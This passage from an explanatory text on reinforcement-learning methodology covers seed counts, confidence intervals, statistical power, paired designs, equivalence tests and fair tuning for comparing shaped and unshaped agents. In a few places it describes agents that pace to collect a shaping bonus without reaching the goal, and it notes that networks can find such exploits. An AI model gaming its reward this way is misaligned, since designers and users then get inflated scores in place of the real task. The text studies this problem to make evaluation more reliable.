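Jordan and colleagues tested the bootstrap on a larger scale. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks and treated the results as the true values. They drew 1,000 simulated studies for each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and counted how often the 95% intervals for the algorithms' overall scores missed the true scores. The miss rate fell to the intended 5% only at 10, 50 or 100 seeds per task, depending on how they weighted the tasks. Where ten seeds were enough, it was because the intervals were too wide to distinguish the algorithms. With all tasks weighted equally,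 the average interval was still 0.15 wide at 100 seeds, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Intervals based on the t-distribution were significantly wider still.

They advise against relying on bootstrap intervals in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm and task. That figure is for ranking several algorithms by a combined score when all the intervals must hold at once. It does not apply directly to comparing one shaped and one unshaped agent on one task, where evidence from Colas and from Patterson suggests that about 20 to 30 runs may be enough. But it does mean that the one, three or five seeds used in many highly cited papers are too few to rank algorithms that perform similarly.

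Jordan and colleagues doubt that the field will ever be able to run enough seeds. They recommend more experiments on how an algorithm works, such as testing whether a larger novelty bonus leads an agent to visit more states. Some of these experiments need only short training runs from a saved checkpoint. Researchers who can do only five runs can also print all five scores, which takes little space and lets readers see two clusters of scores that an interval would hide.

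### Single runs of language models

Training a language model can be so expensive that researchers train only once per reward. Many then report an interval calculated from the test questions. A model that answers half of a 30-question test correctly has a standard error of about 9 percentage points as an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions. A larger test reduces that error but, like extra evaluation episodes, does not reduce the variation between training runs.

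*What Broke & Why* accepts a single seed for some measurements, such as how fast a model generates text, where repeating the measurement on the same model covers the relevant variation. One seed is not enough to establish a gain of two percentage points in accuracy from reinforcement learning, because variation between seeds is larger than the gain. As a general principle, the book accepts one seed if signals within the run, such as a small spread across prompts, show that variation between seeds must be small. This principle is more doubtful, because a small σ_episode does not imply a small σ_run.

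That inference would have failed in *Why2Speak* (2026). The paper trained a model with two different rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds each, and measured how far the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The accuracy reward gave scores of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by 0.056, which is about the standard error of that difference. Yet all six runs showed a statistically significant effect against their own controls, including the one with the negative score.

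## Comparing shaped and unshaped agents when results are noisy

Comparing two training methods is harder than measuring one, because chance affects both averages. Shaping adds to the difficulty because the sum of the shaping terms also varies from run to run, and may be higher in runs where task performance is lower.

### What shaping does to the spread of returns

Shaped return is task return plus the sum of the shaping terms, so its variance has three parts:

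Var(shaped return) = Var(task return) + Var(shaping sum) + 2 × Cov(task return, shaping sum)

The covariance is positive if runs that do better at the task also collect more shaping reward, and negative if they collect less.

Suppose that 60% of training runs in the corridor produce an agent that walks straight to the goal and 40% produce one that never reaches it. The variance of task return is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 regardless of the shaping, but the variance of shaped return depends on the bonus and on what the failing agents do.

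| Shaping | Failing agents | Task return | Shaping sum | Twice the covariance | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per forward step | Stand still | 0.24 | 0.24 | +0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 per forward step | Pace | 0.24 | 3.84 | −1.92 | 2.16 |
| 0.025 per forward step | Pace | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Potential, set to zero where an episode stops | Either | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

With a bonus of 0.025, walking and pacing both earn 1.25. Every run therefore has the same shaped return, even though two in five never reach the goal. A researcher could easily mistake this lack of spread for reliable training.

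The potential in the last row adds no variance because every episode starts in the same cell. If the starting cell varied, its potential would change from one episode to the next and add noise unrelated to the agent. Testing both agents from the same starting cells would remove that noise from the comparison.

Scoring every agent on the original reward keeps the variance of the summed shaping rewards out of the comparison, but shaping can also change how much performance varies from agent to agent. In the door-unlocking task DoorKey-8×8, success varied widely among agents with model-written rewards, while agents without shaping nearly always failed. Welch's t-test allows for this difference because it doesn't assume that the two groups have equal variance.

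Shaped return can clearly improve while the change in task success remains uncertain. Suppose designers train the part-placing robot five times with a grasp bonus and five times without it, then score all ten agents on both measures.

| Measure | With bonus | Without bonus | Standard deviation between runs | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped return | 9 | 6 | 1 | +3 (1.5 to 4.5) |
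| Success rate | 45% | 40% | 20 points | +5 points (−24 to +34) |

The bonus has almost certainly raised shaped return, but the designers can't tell whether the robot places more parts. They also haven't shown that the shaping is misleading, because a true 20-point increase in the success rate would also fit these results.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a true difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose shaping raises average task return by 30, and the standard deviation between runs is 60 for both methods. With n runs per method, the standard error of the difference is 60 × √(2/n). For n = 5, the standard error is 37.9, which is larger than the true difference of 30.

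The usual approximation for the number of runs per method is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 60² / 30² ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Runs per method | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.9 | 11% |
| 10 | 26.8 | 19% |
| 20 | 19.0 | 34% |
| 30 | 15.5 | 48% |
| 63 | 10.7 | 80% |

Halving the true difference to 15 would quadruple the requirement to about 250 runs per method.

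Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. With five runs per agent and a measured spread close to the true one, a difference must be at least 87 to be significant, nearly three times the true gain of 30. If researchers published only the significant results from such studies, the published results would greatly overestimate the benefits of shaping.

Studies with few runs remained common after Henderson's group drew attention to the problem. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues surveyed the reinforcement learning papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2022 in *AdaStop* (2023). Of the 18 papers that used a popular set of simulated robots, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten.

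Colas and colleagues calculated the statistical power of a comparison between two versions of DDPG that add random noise differently. In a pilot study with five runs of each, the averages differed by 1,382 points, but Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that the test would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time with five runs each and 19% with ten. When they used ten runs each, the p-value was 0.0037. These miss rates assume a one-sided test, which can detect an advantage in only one direction. By the same method, a two-sided test would miss the difference about two-thirds of the time with five runs each and 31% with ten.

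They also used the difference found in the pilot as the size of effect to detect, which is risky because a pilot's estimate is very noisy. Designers would do better to use the smallest improvement that would matter to them.

The pilot is still needed to estimate the standard deviation. In another example from Colas and colleagues, the true standard deviation is 1, and detecting a difference of 0.9 takes 17 runs per method. If the pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 0.4, the calculation gives only 7. When scores are normally distributed, about one in six five-run pilots underestimates it by at least that much. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main study than the calculation gives.

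### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can sometimes reduce the noise by pairing runs. They train one shaped and one unshaped agent from the same seed, subtract one score from the other, and analyse the differences. If ρ is the correlation between paired scores and σ is the standard deviation between runs, each difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, pairing halves the variance, so the example needs about 32 pairs, or 64 training runs instead of 126.

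Patterson and colleagues explain that a seed may give both agents a difficult starting state that affects all their later learning, and that subtracting one agent's result from the other's on the same seed removes much of this shared effect. They also warn that checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a weak test. When both methods have the same spread, the difference has to be about 41% larger to separate the intervals than to pass an ordinary unpaired test.

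In deep reinforcement learning, sharing a seed between the shaped and unshaped agents may produce very little correlation between their results. The seed can give both agents the same initial network weights and the same sequence of random numbers. But the shaped agent receives different rewards, so its first updates differ, and it soon chooses different actions and reaches different states. A random number that makes one robot's gripper slip may then have no effect on the other robot. The agents can also stop receiving the same random numbers at the same steps if the shaping code draws some of its own, for instance to initialize the networks for a novelty bonus. Correlation is more likely when the seed determines something that persists through training, such as the map on which both agents train.

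If the correlation is zero, pairing makes a small study slightly less precise, because the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.776 with five pairs but 2.306 with two independent groups of five. A short pilot estimates the correlation poorly, since ten pairs of unrelated scores will show a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 about 40% of the time. A pilot that small does not justify halving the number of planned runs.

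Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, used a paired design that would also suit a shaping study. Their agents treated a simulated patient or controlled traffic lights, and in both tasks a hidden sequence of events permanently changed how the environment behaved. They trained five kinds of agent on the same 50 random seeds, with one run per seed. To compare two kinds, they subtracted one's score from the other's for each seed and calculated a bootstrap interval from the 50 differences. They also tested every agent on the same 50 evaluation seeds, so no agent could benefit from an easier set of episodes.

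This design could not match the paired runs completely. The agents that stored their estimates in a table used the random number generator identically for the environment, but the deep agents first drew a separate stream of numbers for their network weights. Corazza and colleagues report no correlation between paired runs, so readers can't tell how much the pairing helped. The intervals were still narrow, because there were 50 seeds and runs differed little. On the patient task, where the return was about 84, agents that had to infer the hidden sequence ended 0.1 points below agents that knew it, with an interval for the difference from −0.3 to +0.1.

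### When no difference appears

With 11% power, nearly nine in ten studies of a shaping term that really adds 30 to task return would find no significant difference. Colas and colleagues point out that a nonsignificant result means only that the evidence is too weak to establish a difference.

Researchers often treat a statistically nonsignificant difference as evidence of equality. Li and Shi compared their two game-playing designs on seven Atari games and called five of the results ties. In two of these ties, the new design scored 21% and 33% below the old one, with p-values of 0.50 and 0.39 from 12 episodes each. These results don't establish that the new design is worse on those games, but they can't rule out that it is much worse.

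To show that shaping makes no important difference, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They conclude that two agents are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% threshold.

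Suppose a shaped agent and an unshaped agent each succeed in 60 of 100 episodes. The measured difference is zero, with a standard error of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 6.9 percentage points. The 90% interval runs from −11.4 to +11.4 points, so researchers can call the agents equivalent under a margin of 15 points but not under one of 10. They have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick 12 points and declare the agents equivalent.

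If both agents have a true success rate of 60%, showing that they are equivalent to within 10 percentage points with 80% power takes about 410 episodes per agent. A margin of 5 points would take four times as many.

This test compares only those two trained agents. To compare the training methods, researchers have to account for variation between training runs, which evaluating each agent for more episodes does not reduce. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, showing that the methods are equivalent within 10 points takes about 69 runs per method.

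Some designers use shaping for another benefit, such as faster training, and only need to know that it does no serious harm. They can check just the lower end of the interval. In the example, they could rule out a loss of more than 11.4 points at the 5% level.

Showing that shaping is misleading often requires an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test is enough if shaped return rises and success significantly falls. But if success appears flat, the researchers have to show that any improvement is too small to matter, which a study with five runs per method can rarely do.

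### Choosing the best of many rewards

Designers usually try several shaping terms and keep the one with the highest score. On average, that score overstates the term's true performance, even if they measured every candidate correctly. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and each has its own five independent runs, with a standard deviation of 60. Each average then has a standard error of 27, and the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 standard errors, or 41 points, above their common mean. This illusory gain is larger than the real gain of 30 in the power calculation. With 100 candidates, it would be about 2.5 standard errors, or 67 points.

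The remedy is to retrain the winning agent with fresh seeds and report only the new results. Booth and colleagues got this kind of protection by re-running extreme cases with 1,000 trials. The unshaped baseline also needs fresh runs if the designers chose its settings by comparing scores.

Fresh runs give a fair estimate of how well the chosen reward performs, but a better candidate may have been rejected by chance. Patterson and colleagues warn that 100 fresh runs can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong candidate's performance. This matters more for claims about the best that shaping can achieve than for checking whether a chosen reward works.

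Patterson and colleagues also propose a less compute-intensive way to show how uncertain the choice is. Researchers run every candidate about ten times. They then resample each candidate's scores and record the highest average, repeating this many times without further training. The recorded averages show how much the winning score could vary, but they are still biased upward because each is the highest of several noisy averages.

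When researchers cannot do new runs, they can choose a setting on some seeds and score it on the others. Li and Shi did this for a setting that controlled how randomly their agents chose actions. For each of three seeds, they picked the setting that did best on the other two and recorded its score on the third. The new design had appeared to win four of the seven games when both designs used a single setting, but it won two under this fairer procedure. A shaping study would have to hold out complete training runs instead of game seeds.

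### Giving both agents the same tuning

Fresh runs remove the luck from the winner's score but not the advantage of better tuning. When Patterson and colleagues compared agents on Lunar Lander, a simple agent looked much better than a freely available version of DQN whose settings came from another environment, but DQN improved greatly once they retuned it.

They recommend testing, at a minimum, the same number of settings for each method. A shaped agent has extra settings, such as the weight on the shaping term. If the designers try three learning rates with each of four weights, they test 12 combinations, so they should also test 12 settings for the unshaped agent, such as different learning rates or amounts of exploration. Reusing the shaped agent's best learning rate would be unfair, because Booth and colleagues found that changing the learning settings can almost completely change how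 reward functions rank.

Trying the same number of settings for each agent still doesn't guarantee equal tuning effort, because designers know their own method better and choose more sensible values for it. Patterson and colleagues suggest putting the new method at a disadvantage if an equal comparison would require too much computation. Designers could, for instance, try twice as many settings for the unshaped agent as for the shaped one. If the shaped agent still does better on fresh seeds, unequal tuning is an unlikely explanation.

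### Repeated tests and adaptive stopping

Suppose designers test ten useless shaping terms against an unshaped agent, each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The chance is somewhat lower if all ten tests share the same unshaped runs. The *Bonferroni correction*, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test here needs a p-value below 0.005. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, but it raises the number of runs per method in the earlier power calculation from 63 to about 107.

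Every task, measure and checkpoint on which the designers would have claimed a success counts as a test. They can avoid most of the penalty for multiple tests by naming one main comparison before the final runs and presenting the rest as exploratory.

Checking the same comparison repeatedly has a similar effect. A researcher who tests after each of five equal batches of runs, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Mathieu and colleagues' AdaStop method accounts for these repeated checks. Researchers choose a batch size, such as five runs per agent, and a maximum, such as 30. After each batch, the software shuffles the scores between the agents many times to estimate the differences that chance alone would produce. If the observed difference is extreme enough, testing stops. Otherwise, researchers train another batch, up to the maximum.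 The thresholds for stopping also account for comparisons among more than two agents.

On Half-Cheetah, five runs each were enough to separate SAC and PPO, two standard algorithms. On Hopper, ten runs were enough to show that SAC beat two other algorithms, but 30 runs did not separate it from PPO. Mathieu and colleagues describe SAC and PPO as performing equally on Hopper, but "unresolved" would be more accurate because, as they explain elsewhere, the test is inconclusive when it reaches the maximum number of runs.

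Adaptive stopping saves the most training when differences are large. If the true gain is 30 and the standard deviation is 60, a single test at 30 runs would detect the gain less than half the time, and an adaptive test with the same maximum would usually reach 30 runs without detecting it.

AdaStop's guarantee for small samples also concerns the whole distribution of scores, not the average. Suppose 60% of shaped agents always succeed and the other 40% always fail, while every unshaped agent succeeds in 60% of its episodes. Both groups average 60% success, but their scores are distributed differently, so AdaStop would be right to report a difference. A reader might wrongly conclude from this that one group has the higher average. AdaStop also compares agents on only one task at a time.

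### A comparison in order

Designers can avoid most of these problems by making their decisions in the following order.

1. Choose the task metric and the smallest improvement worth having. If the study might conclude that shaping makes no difference, choose the equivalence margin as well.
2. Decide which checkpoints count. In the patient task, 39 of the 50 runs of one deep agent dropped from triggering the helpful change in at least 90% of episodes to 20% or less at least once during the last 20 checkpoints. Anyone who chose a checkpoint afterwards could have reported either figure.
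3. Give the shaped and unshaped agents the same number of settings and the same training budget, including any trial runs used to revise the reward.
4. Select one candidate of each kind by the task metric, never by shaped return.
5. Estimate the standard deviation from the tuning runs or a separate pilot, and calculate the number of final runs with some allowance for error. For adaptive stopping, fix the batch size and maximum now.
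6. Name the main comparison and set a stricter threshold for any others.
7. Train both agents on fresh seeds, in pairs if the seed fixes something lasting, and test them on the same new episodes.
8. Average the episodes within each run, then calculate the interval for the difference between methods. Keep the runs that failed to learn, and report how many there were.
9. Call the result better, worse, equivalent or unresolved according to the interval and the margin. Use shaped return and the separate reward terms to explain the result, not to decide it.

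### When training runs are expensive

Few projects have the computing resources to do all of this. Testing ten settings of each kind of agent with five runs per setting takes 100 runs, and the final comparison in the example takes another 126. If each run takes a day, one machine would need more than seven months to finish all 226. Patterson and colleagues advise researchers with limited computing resources to choose a question they can answer with those resources instead of running a weak version of a larger study.

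Testing whether a bonus harms an agent that has already begun to learn takes relatively few runs. Designers can save a checkpoint from each of several training runs and continue it twice, once with the bonus and once without. Since both copies start with the same skills, their scores may be closely correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, about nine pairs would be enough to detect a difference of 30 when the scores have a standard deviation of 60. Each pair has to come from a different original run, because nine continuations of one checkpoint would show only how that agent responds.

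If the designers suspect a particular fault, they could also test for it in a small environment, such as a grid where an agent can collect the bonus repeatedly without finishing, and train hundreds of agents there. Patterson and colleagues argue that experiments explaining why an algorithm fails tend to generalise better than rankings do. A failure in the grid would reveal a risk to check in the full task, but success would not rule out the fault, since larger networks sometimes find exploits that smaller ones miss.

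A team that only wants to deploy one robot may not need to compare training methods. It can train a few agents with each reward, keep the best one from each group, and compare those two on several hundred new episodes. The result would show which of the two agents to install, but not which reward to use for the next robot.
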